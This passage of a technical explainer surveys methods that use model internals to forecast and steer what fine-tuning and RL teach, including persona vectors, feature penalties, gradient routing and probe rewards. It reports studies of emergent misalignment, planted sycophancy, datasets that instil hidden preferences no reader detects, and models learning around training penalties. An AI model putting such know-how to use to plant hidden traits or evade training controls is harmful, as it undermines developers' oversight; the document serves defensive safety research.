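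where $a$ is the activation for a prompt and answer. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one training answer scores 3.0 for flattery and the model's own answer scores 2.5. Another training answer scores only 2.0, but the model's own scores 0.2. The first answer is more flattering, but its projection difference is 0.5, against 1.8 for the second, so the second should change the model more. The average over a dataset forecasts how far training will shift the trait, and sorting the examples by $P$ shows which ones to inspect or remove.

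A vector extracted before training is useful only if it still represents the same trait afterwards, and there is some evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona vectors from checkpoints during pre-training and found that they still steered the same traits in the post-trained model. These directions formed early in pre-training and then stabilised, so they may last better than individual dictionary features.

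Persona vectors can also prevent a shift during training. In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations while the model trains, then removes it afterwards. This reduces what the model has to learn. Suppose the model gives a flattering training answer a probability of 0.01, so its loss is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$. With the flattery vector added, the probability rises to 0.20 and the loss falls to 1.6. The vector has removed about two-thirds of the loss without any change to the weights, so learning to flatter would now reduce the loss much less. The model can still learn whatever else is in the answer.

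Bhalla and colleagues found that steering during training substantially reduced the traits they had planted. For refusals, the result depended more on which answers they steered. They first steered the model away from refusal on the preferred answers, hoping it would learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful answers only from 19.7% to 17.9%. It also made the refusal direction less effective for steering after training, which suggests that the model had partly learned to work around the intervention. They then steered on the rejected answers, so that the steering accounted for part of the preference against refusing, and harmful answers fell to 8.8%.

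### Influence functions

An older approach asks how the trained model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. For a behaviour measured by $\phi$, such as the loss on a chosen test answer, the influence of example $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Suppose a model has one weight, with $\nabla\phi = 2$, $\nabla L(z) = -3$ and $H = 6$. The influence is $-2 \times (-3)/6 = 1$, so giving the example a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss raises $\phi$ by about $\epsilon$.

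For a language model, $H$ is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The results can also be superficial. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most influential examples mostly shared words with the test answer. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on one answer with the activation along a concept's direction, such as a persona vector.

They then simplify the formula to show how it relates to the faster methods. If they treat both $H$ and the matrix linking the activations of the test and training texts as the identity, the formula reduces to the inner product of the concept's direction with the gradient. This is almost McGrath's score, but without the weighting by the feature's strength, so his decomposition is roughly a crude influence function for every feature at once. Replacing the gradient with the difference between the training answer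 and the model's own answer then gives the projection difference, though this last step is plausible rather than proven.

The simpler methods are much faster. On 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170. The projection difference took 142 seconds, most likely because the model has to write its own answers. Using only $v \cdot a(x, y)$, which doesn't need those answers, took 57 seconds, but it can flag examples that resemble what the model already writes, and training on those would hardly change the model. At these speeds, a dataset the size of Dolci would take about three and a half days with influence functions, ten hours with the projection difference and four hours with $v \cdot a(x, y)$ alone.

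To test accuracy, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half the examples were faulty, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on these datasets makes a model misbehave well outside their subject. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and measured how "evil" or sycophantic it was. Concept Influence worked best for the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, and the fast methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Kowal is also an author of *Anatomy of Post-Training*, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

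Developers could also build attribution into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an architecture that finds relevant training data about 500 times faster than influence functions. The paper doesn't claim to estimate causal influence for trillions of tokens.

Any method that traces a behaviour to individual examples may work poorly if many examples each contribute a little. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of examples was critical for learning a concept. This fits the failed attempt to remove the fan fiction, where the examples the tool flagged weren't the only source of the behaviour.

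### When the data look harmless

The obvious alternative to all these methods is to have a language model read the dataset. It could probably notice invented links or praise for nonsense if someone showed it the right pairs, but it should do worse when the lesson isn't visible in the text. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested datasets that give a model a preference for something, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, even though the text seems unrelated to it.

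The method averages the model's activations at the last token of each example in the dataset. It then adds a multiple of this average to the activations while the model, not yet trained on the dataset, answers questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning (%) | Forecast (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
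| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

A keyword search and GPT-4o reading the data both forecast zero for every target. People and language models had already screened the examples to remove visible links to the target, so the comparison was bound to favour predictions from activations. The result shows that a reader can miss what a dataset will teach when the link is hidden, but not how well a reader would do on ordinary preference data.

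The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close, but the one for Reagan is far too low and the one for New York has the wrong sign. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the New York figure, to 0.8%, so most of the fall seems to come from fine-tuning itself rather than the hidden preference. The dataset's average activation doesn't capture this effect.

Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of multiples. A developer can't choose the multiple this way before training the model, because they have no outcome to compare with. The forecasts took roughly a fifth of the GPU time of fine-tuning, which makes them less attractive when fine-tuning is short and the developer could simply train and test the model.

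The method correctly forecast that each of four datasets would make the model less safe, but it ranked them badly. It forecast the fewest unsafe answers after training on insecure code (44.9%), so a developer using the forecasts to choose the safest dataset would have chosen that one. It forecast the most after training on harmless instructions with no safety topics (52.1%). The actual rates were 45.4% for insecure code and 44.9% for the harmless instructions, and the highest was 47.9%, for secure code.

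### Conditions under which a forecast fails

The same data can have different effects with different training settings. When Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Dolci, they had to add the traits to the supervised fine-tuning data too, because the preference data alone did not bring them out at the settings they used. A higher learning rate and a lower $\beta$ could have brought the traits out instead, but would have somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. A forecast made only from the preference pairs would be the same whichever settings were used.

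The effect of training also depends on what the model already does. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to increase general sycophancy, but its tests showed little change. The model was already quite sycophantic before DPO, and the team found little data with clear flattery outside the physics questions. A forecast can also miss problems that arise only when concepts are combined. Praise and physics may each be harmless in most of the dataset but cause trouble together.

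Another limit is that persona vectors can only forecast traits that somebody has thought to describe, and SAE features can only forecast concepts in the dictionary. Wang and colleagues could forecast the direction of the Reagan preference from four examples, but every example in that dataset carried the preference. They expect forecasting to be harder when most of the data are ordinary, as they would be in practice.

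Developers can measure how much the activations add to a forecast on their own data. Before training, they could write down the ten largest changes they forecast from features, then ask a language model to read a sample of the same pairs and make ten forecasts of its own. After training their model, they could have someone check all twenty forecasts without knowing which list each came from.

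## Changing what fine-tuning teaches

A developer who knows that a dataset will teach a model something unwanted can change the data, as Goodfire did when it removed 5% of the preference pairs to undo a loss of safety. This is usually the simplest fix, but it doesn't work when the same text teaches both something useful and something unwanted, like arithmetic written in pirate speech, or when no particular example causes the problem.

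The alternatives all keep the data. The developer can add a loss term that penalizes the model for learning the unwanted lesson, alter the activations during training, or control which weights each example's gradient can update.

### A penalty on language features

Multilingual models sometimes slip into a language nobody asked for, such as Chinese in the middle of a Thai answer. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, tried to train this out of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. They first looked for SAE features specific to one language $L$, scoring each feature $s$ by

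$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average strength on text in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ its average over the other languages. The highest-scoring features became the language's features.

In answers that drifted into Chinese, the score of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens just before the first Chinese one. Subtracting the feature's direction at the last of these tokens made the switch less likely, while subtracting an English feature had little effect. That is the control missing from the single example in *Qwen-Scope*. But a large enough subtraction can damage other abilities, and someone has to apply it every time the model runs. The researchers therefore moved the correction into training:

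$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features for the unwanted language, $f_s(x)$ is the SAE's score for feature $s$ before it replaces negative values with zero, and $\alpha_j$ is the average score on text in language $j$. The penalty applies only to text in other languages, so the model can still learn from Chinese examples.

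Suppose a Chinese feature averages −1.5 on Thai text and scores −2, −0.5 and 1 on three Thai tokens. The excesses over that average are 0, 1 and 2.5, so the mean penalty is 1.17. With a threshold of zero, only the third token would be penalized, although the second is already unusual for Thai. In the experiments, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese in 0.22% of answers when the threshold was the average, compared with 0.49% when it was zero.

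The table shows how often each model switched to Chinese after training on 210,000 examples. The plain penalty lowers the predicted probability of tokens in the unwanted language and doesn't require an SAE. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, used here to reward answers that stayed in the right language.

| Model | Ordinary SFT (%) | SFT, then GRPO (%) | SFT with plain penalty (%) | SFT with feature penalty (%) |
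|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The feature penalty beat the plain penalty in all 30 combinations of model, language and dataset size that Deng and colleagues tested, and it at least halved switching in 23 of them. This is some of the better evidence that reading activations helps training, because the plain penalty uses the same data and targets the same fault at the output. But for Chinese in Qwen3-8B, the feature penalty's advantage was only 0.04 points. The same model's switching to Korean fell by 83%, so model size alone doesn't explain the Chinese result. Perhaps Qwen3-8B, which is especially strong in Chinese, represents the language along more directions than the penalty covered.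 That would fit the finding that penalising several features and several layers worked better than penalising one.

In models trained on 110,000 examples, the penalty on Chinese had small side effects on benchmark scores, some good and some bad. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.9 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and lost 2.1 on MGSM, a multilingual maths test. Qwen3-8B gained 2.4 points on a coding test but lost 2.1 on MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. With the plain penalty, it lost 8.0 points on HellaSwag. Llama gained 4.1 points on coding, which is hard to attribute to a reduction in stray Chinese, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

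A penalty like this requires knowing when the feature is unwanted. For languages, this can be determined from the language of each training example. The Qwen team considered the same method for endless repetition, where a model gets stuck writing the same passage over and over. *Qwen-Scope* reports that the features involved were also active when the model repeated a question at a user's request or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. Penalising them could have damaged the model's ability to repeat text when it should, so the team chose a different method.

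### Why projecting out the gradient fails

For the pirate text, the obvious repair is to find the pirate direction $d$ and remove it from every gradient $g$ before updating the weights:

$$g' = g - (g \cdot d)\,d$$

where $d$ has length 1. McGrath predicts that the model will eventually find another way to express the concept. A simplified example shows why. Let activations have two coordinates, with the pirate feature pointing along $(1, 0)$, and suppose the model's tendency to write pirate words depends on the activation's dot product with $(0.8, 0.6)$. The feature is a good but imperfect match for what produces the words.

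Training on pirate text pushes the activation along $(0.8, 0.6)$, and each unit of this push raises the tendency by $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Projection reduces the push to $(0, 0.6)$, which still raises the tendency by 0.36. The model therefore still learns the tendency, but more slowly. If the gradient stays the same and each step applies a tenth of it, a rise of 3.6 takes 100 steps with the projection and 36 without it.

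Even a perfect direction would block only one way of learning to produce pirate words. Later layers could learn to produce them from another signal, such as the presence of arithmetic in the text. The training answers contain pirate words, so any change that makes those words more likely lowers the loss.

Goodfire concludes from this that an intervention shouldn't oppose what the model is learning from the data, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". (Backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients.) The company's essay gives no measurements to support the principle.

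### A test of fighting the data

The closest published test uses a penalty instead of projection. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. This caused emergent misalignment, with 40% of answers to unrelated prompts misaligned, compared with none before training. The paper aimed to prevent this while still letting the model learn to give bad financial advice, which is a harder test than most developers would face.

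They chose the features to penalise in three stages:

1. Compare the original model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts, and keep the SAE features whose average strength changed most.
2. Steer with each feature. Keep it if adding the change makes the original model misbehave and reversing the change makes the misaligned model behave better.
3. Rank the remaining features by their strongest effect before more than a set share of answers (10%, for example) becomes incoherent.

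This left 20 features in layer 20 of 32. During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processed the same text. If a feature's strength moved from the copy's value in the harmful direction, the penalty grew with the square of the difference. For example, a harmful feature with strength 2.0 in the copy and 2.5 in the model being fine-tuned adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the penalty. If its strength in the model being fine-tuned is 1.5 instead, it adds nothing.

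A moderate penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 21%. A penalty a hundred times stronger cut them to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the 12 layers after the penalised one worked better, cutting misaligned answers from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its usual level.

The same 20 features also worked when the researchers fine-tuned on other subjects, including bad legal advice and insecure code. Across six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by 93% on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. Penalising random features, or features chosen by the first stage alone without the steering tests, reduced misalignment only partially at best.

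All these results come from one pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- **The features changed meaning.** The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which is some evidence against this. But reconstruction error is an average, so it could miss a change in 20 features.
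- **Later layers worked around the penalty.** Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers, so they weren't necessary for it.
- **Earlier layers found other directions.** Replacing the activation at layer 20 with the original model's, at each new token, removed the misalignment. A fresh search of that layer also found new features that could control it.

The third explanation fits best. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training.

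So the principle holds up fairly well, but how long training lasts matters. Training against what the data teaches worked for one pass through the data, and many fine-tuning runs are no longer than that. The language penalty conflicts less with the data, since ordinary training data seldom encourages stray Chinese in a Thai answer, so it should be less likely to fail with longer training. Pirate speech is the worst case, because a model can't fit the training text without it.

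### Taking a concept away during training

Changing the activations alters what the model has available while it learns. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes an unwanted direction from the activations during training:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

After training, the developer stops removing the concept. The formula looks like gradient projection, but the later layers don't receive the concept during training, so they can't rely on it to fit the data.

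A model might learn to give bad financial advice either by strengthening a general tendency to harm people or by learning false claims about finance. If the general tendency is easier to strengthen, ordinary training may strengthen it, and the harm then spreads to other subjects. If the direction that represents the tendency is removed, strengthening it no longer lowers the loss, so learning the false claims becomes the better way to do so.

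This can't work for the pirate text. In the two-coordinate example, ablation leaves the same gradient as projection, $(0, 0.6)$, and the answers still require pirate words. Ablation also needs directions that cover the concept well, or the model could rebuild it from what remains.

Preventative steering does the reverse: it supplies the concept during training, so that the weights don't need to change to supply it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with preventative steering and three other methods: prompts that request the bad behaviour during training, steering the finished model, and a penalty on any departure from the original model's output probabilities. At similar performance on the narrow task, their method reduced misalignment most. They didn't include concept ablation in the comparison.

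### Sending a lesson to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted lesson but controls where it is stored. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gave each training example or token a mask $m$, usually made of zeros and ones, and replaced the activation $a$ at chosen layers with

$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\mathrm{stop}$ keeps a value but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The activation doesn't change. If the gradient for three neurons is $(0.4, -0.2, 0.5)$ and the mask is $(0, 0, 1)$, only the third neuron's 0.5 passes back to earlier weights. After training, the developer deletes the third neuron.

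In one experiment, the researchers sent the gradients for the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in a 303-million-parameter model. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate later included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had never routed. They call this absorption, and their explanation is that routed examples build something useful in the chosen place, which also helps with related text, so building it again elsewhere would help less.

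Absorption matters because labels are rarely complete. In a small model trained on children's stories, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the knowledge than deleting the labelled stories before training did. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more data.

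They also tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the neurons at first raised the loss more on general text than on the biology test (1.94 against 1.69), so the model needed repair. After 32 steps of training on general text and a brief attempt to reteach the biology, the increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on the biology test. The biology loss also stayed higher on tokens they hadn't routed.

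A later version masks the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. This is less disruptive, because blocking a gradient at an activation also changes the gradients of every earlier weight that depends on it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also switched off the disposable weights on some of the text they wanted the model to keep learning from, so that the rest of the model learned to work without those weights.

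They first tested removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the remaining weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish. This leakage was lower in larger models, though this model was the largest they tested.

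Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on general topics, the model did worse on biology than one trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without the biology, chemistry, medicine and environment articles. To test how thoroughly the knowledge had been removed, they retrained the models on biology until each matched an unfiltered model.

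| Method | Retraining steps to recover the biology |
|---|---|
| Removing the knowledge after training | 50 |
| Deleting biology articles | 325 |
| Deleting biology and related articles | 350 |
| Masking gradients | 350 |

On this measure, masking has little advantage over deleting the biology articles, and it makes learning everything else about 5% to 6% less efficient. Its main benefit is that the model can keep more of the related knowledge. It also gives the developer two models from one run, one with the biology and one without. Someone could still paste the missing biology into a prompt, and the researchers expect masking to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering.

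Gradient routing follows the principle of not fighting backprop, since the weights still learn what the data teach. But all these language models were trained from scratch, while a model about to be fine-tuned already has the concept spread through its weights. Routing also requires knowing which tokens teach the unwanted behavior. In the pirate text, the same sentence teaches both pirate speech and arithmetic, so routing the whole sentence to disposable weights would discard the arithmetic too. Feature strengths might provide finer labels.

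### Asking which data would build a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the internal structure they want and calculate which training examples should count more or less. They work at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Let $\mu$ be a list of measurements of the model's structure and $h$ the weights on different kinds of data. For small changes,

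$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\mathrm{target}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $\chi$ is a susceptibility, the effect of one kind of data on one measurement. The second equation reverses the first, using the pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ to find the smallest change in the data that should produce the target or come as close to it as possible.

In one experiment, a small transformer had to accept half of a set of bracket strings and reject the rest. It could solve the training examples by checking either that every bracket closes properly or that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out strings like "))((", for which the two rules give different answers.

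The measurement here was the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower where the loss is flatter. According to the theory, if two solutions fit the data equally well, training should favour the one with the lower LLC. Suppose each unit of weight added to example A raises the nesting rule's LLC by 3, each unit added to example B raises the counting rule's LLC by 2, and neither has any other effect. To lower the nesting rule's LLC by 0.6 and raise the counting rule's by 0.6, a developer would reduce A's weight by 0.2 and increase B's by 0.3.

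To test this, the researchers added strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the strings that distinguish the rules. Accuracy is near zero for a model that only counts.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With strings predicted to make nesting harder | 0.004 |
| With strings predicted to make counting harder | 0.497 |

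Both changes moved the models in the intended direction, but one worked for a different reason than predicted. The last set of strings was predicted to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but it lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered the nesting rule's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for an equation that describes small changes.

A developer who knew both rules could have just added "))((" with the right answer. Patterning would be more useful when nobody can write such examples, but in this experiment the researchers had to measure models that had already learned each rule.

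In their other experiment, which did not require rival solutions, they identified tokens linked to the mechanism that continues repeated sequences and changed how much each counted in training a 3-million-parameter language model. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the mechanism from forming, while giving them four times the normal weight made it form sooner and more strongly. These results show that data can control internal structure in very small models. Since the method changes what training rewards, it adds no separate constraint that the model could learn to get around.

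### What to measure afterwards

The first thing to test is the model's behaviour, on prompts that weren't used to choose the features. Detecting a change in a rare fault takes many prompts. At the rates for Qwen3-1.7B, 500 answers would contain about four switches to Chinese before the repair and one after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers, the expected numbers are 81 and 22. Training one copy well past the planned stopping point is also worthwhile, because misalignment in the financial-advice experiment returned only with further training.

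A low reading on the penalised feature is weak evidence that the training worked, since training directly pushed that reading down. A better check is to train a new probe for the concept on the finished model, or to repeat the search for features that control the behaviour. Finding the concept with the new probe isn't necessarily a failure, because a model should still represent Chinese to be able to read it. The developer mainly needs to know whether that representation influences answers that should be in Thai.

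General benchmarks can reveal some damage to unrelated abilities, but the most likely damage is to legitimate uses of the suppressed concept. The developer should test these directly, for example by asking for a Chinese translation after suppressing Chinese, or asking the model to copy out a paragraph after suppressing repetition. They should also train another copy of the model with the same penalty on random features. If that copy's benchmark scores change just as much, the damage probably comes from the penalty in general and not from losing the concept.

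## Using internal signals in reinforcement learning

Before supervised fine-tuning, a developer can read the training text, run it through the model and predict what the model will learn from it. This isn't possible in reinforcement learning (RL), because the model writes the text during training and its writing changes as it learns. The model also writes far too much for anyone to read. In one run at Goodfire, a 12-billion-parameter model being trained to correct its own mistakes wrote 32,768 short answers at each of 360 steps, about 11.8 million in all.

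Rare faults are a further problem. Many RL methods have the model write a group of answers to each prompt, score them, and compare each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It can therefore discourage a fault only when the fault appears in a group. If a fault occurs in one answer in 1,000 and each group has eight answers, fewer than one group in 100 will contain it.

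### The repetition feature

The Qwen team faced this problem with endless repetition. They collected answers in which a model had started looping on its own and compared each SAE feature's strength on the first and last occurrence of the same token. Comparing a token with itself removes differences that come from the token's meaning. If a feature has strength 0.5 the first time the model writes "ferry" and 12 the last time, the increase is probably related to the repetition.

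One of the features with the largest increases rose sharply around the point where an answer began to loop and stayed high, while a randomly chosen feature stayed near zero. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the repetition features made loops less common, and amplifying them caused loops in otherwise normal answers.

The model used the same features for ordinary copying as for repetitive loops, though the team had expected them to differ. This ruled out the kind of penalty that had reduced stray Chinese. The language of a training example shows whether a Chinese feature is unwanted there, but no such simple rule separates useful copying from a loop. In RL, the reward depends on the whole answer, so the model can keep the features and learn when to stop copying.

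### Adding one bad answer to every group

The team first tried steering the model towards better answers, which training would then reinforce. This failed because steering couldn't supply the exact steps that long reasoning needs. Steering also risked making the text less fluent, and the model might have learned to write that way.

Neither problem matters much for bad answers. They are easier to produce, and the model is learning to avoid them. The revised method adds one to each group:

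1. Take a batch of prompts and a copy of the current model.
2. For each prompt, sample $G-1$ answers in the ordinary way.
3. Sample one more while adding $\alpha d$ to the residual stream at every token, where $d$ is the repetition feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength.
4. Score all $G$ answers and calculate their advantages.
5. Update the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and start again with a new batch.

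Suppose seven normal answers each get a reward of 1 and the looping answer gets 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each normal answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the looping one has −2.65. Without the looping answer, all the rewards would be equal and the advantages would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

Standard DAPO replaces such prompts with others, but the team switched this off because it made training steps longer and less predictable. The added answer therefore both discourages loops and lets the model learn from prompts it already answers well. If all seven normal answers earn 0, though, the looping one scores differently only if the reward also penalises repetition.

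The team compared the method with ordinary DAPO on three models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They measured how often answers to about 10,000 held-out prompts ended in endless repetition. Ordinary DAPO reduced this rate only modestly. With the added answer, the rate fell sharply early in training and became very low in all three models. The team plots the rates but doesn't list them.

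The effects on other abilities were mixed, as the benchmark scores show. Flores tests translation and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Model and training | MGSM | IFEval | LogiQA | HellaSwag | Flores | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before RL | 46.80 | 42.29 | 34.62 | 39.66 | 28.47 | 41.78 |
| Ordinary RL | 46.48 | 40.10 | 36.12 | 39.99 | 29.44 | 41.83 |
| RL with looping answers | 52.36 | 40.42 | 34.88 | 40.93 | 31.06 | 41.67 |
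| Qwen3-8B, before RL | 70.12 | 71.04 | 48.00 | 61.02 | 38.18 | 48.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 70.96 | 70.42 | 47.12 | 60.85 | 38.32 | 48.55 |
| RL with looping answers | 72.40 | 68.96 | 47.12 | 61.97 | 38.74 | 48.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before RL | 76.56 | 71.98 | 48.12 | 70.16 | 40.91 | 51.75 |
| Ordinary RL | 77.64 | 72.29 | 48.38 | 69.53 | 40.87 | 51.43 |
| RL with looping answers | 82.40 | 71.25 | 48.75 | 69.21 | 40.84 | 52.23 |

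Multilingual maths (MGSM) improved most, by 1.4 to 5.9 points over ordinary RL. Perhaps fewer answers got stuck before reaching a result, or the extra signal from easy prompts helped. On IFEval, the two larger models scored 1.5 and 1.0 points lower than with ordinary RL, which could easily be chance. But some IFEval prompts ask the model to repeat the request word for word, and separate scores for those prompts would show whether training had damaged the model's ability to repeat text when asked.

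A simpler method might have worked too, since a short program can fake endless repetition by pasting the same sentence 50 times into an otherwise normal answer. The experiment doesn't compare the two methods, so it shows that adding bad examples works but not that producing them requires an SAE. Steering would be more valuable for a fault that is hard to write by hand.

### A probe that supplies the reward

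Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are common enough to appear in ordinary RL, but they are hard to score because someone has to look up each claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to do most of this scoring in *Features as Rewards*. They work at Goodfire, so the results are self-reported.

The researchers had Gemma 3 12B write long, detailed answers to about 20,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 65 factual claims per answer and checked them by web search, finding 23% unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct or withdraw those claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The researchers used these labels to train four probes. One locates claims, one estimates whether a claim is false, one grades corrections and one grades retractions. Each probe is a small attention network rather than a single direction, so it can combine information from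 many tokens.

A model's activations can reveal a mistake that the model makes anyway. Goodfire's summary of its paper *Features as Rewards* suggests that this may happen because earlier training rewarded the model for confidently making things up, or because the parts of the model that check facts are poorly connected to the parts that write the answer.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The model being trained writes answers to a batch of questions.
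2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads them, and the first two probes flag claims that are probably false.
3. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 short responses that keep, correct or withdraw it.
4. The frozen copy reads these responses. A probe estimates the chance that each correction or retraction succeeded, and this estimate is the basis of the reward.
5. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

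The frozen copy also judges the text, so useless responses can't earn a high reward. An unreadable response gets a reward of −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers subtract an adjustable amount $\lambda$ from the probe's estimate for a retraction and multiply the result by 0.65. $\lambda$ rises when more than 40% of responses are retractions.

For example, if the probes give a correction and a retraction the same estimate of 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the correction gets a reward of 0.8 and the retraction gets $(0.8 - 0.1) \times 0.65 = 0.455$. If the group also contains one vague and one unreadable response, the average reward is 0.26. The correction is 0.54 above that average, and the retraction only 0.19.

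The model learned to withdraw false claims, the easier skill, before it learned to correct them. After 60 steps, it correctly withdrew about half of the false claims that the probes had caught but corrected fewer than 3%. After 360 steps, it withdrew 36% and corrected 16.5%.

### What the 58% includes

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8 without the probes, a 10% reduction.

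The second part comes from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer while the model is still writing. The model then makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, and the number of false claims falls to 9.6. Finally, the model corrects or withdraws about 3.1 of those claims but wrongly changes about 0.9 true ones, a net gain of 2.2. The paper therefore counts 7.4 false claims as remaining, or 42% of the original number.

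| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| RL-trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted responses | 31% |
| SFT model with probes and inserted responses | 39% |
| RL-trained model with probes and inserted responses | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses | 58% |

The 57% comes from the paper's counts of claims per answer. The SFT model trained on the same responses as the reward probes, but the researchers evaluated it with only one random seed, compared with three for the others. RL improved on the original model with the same probes by about 26 points, and on SFT by 18. This is fairly strong evidence that the model learned something useful from the probes' rewards.

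It is less clear whether probes were the best source of reward. Prasad and colleagues also had Gemma rate its own responses from 1 to 10. They used each method to choose the best of 256 responses from the untrained model, and 34% of the probes' choices succeeded, compared with 22% for Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings had made hallucinations more common. But the probes were trained on more than 600,000 responses graded by Gemini with web search, and Gemma's ratings used none of those grades.

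A fairer baseline would be an ordinary reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned to score each answer. Training one on the same labels would show how much the developer gains by reading the middle layers of a frozen model instead.

The cost comparison also favours the probes. The paper puts the computing cost of the probe rewards at $3,818 for the first 300 steps and the cost of having Gemini grade the same responses at $344,064, a factor of 90. The Gemini figure assumes one web search for each of 9.8 million responses at $35 per thousand. At that price, grading the responses used to train the reward probes would have cost about $23,000, which the comparison leaves out. Including it reduces the saving to a factor of about 13, though a developer could reuse the probes in later runs. (Goodfire's summary gives a figure of about $2,500 for the whole run, which doesn't match the paper.)

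The training had little effect on most other measures. The model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the evaluation would miss any error Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

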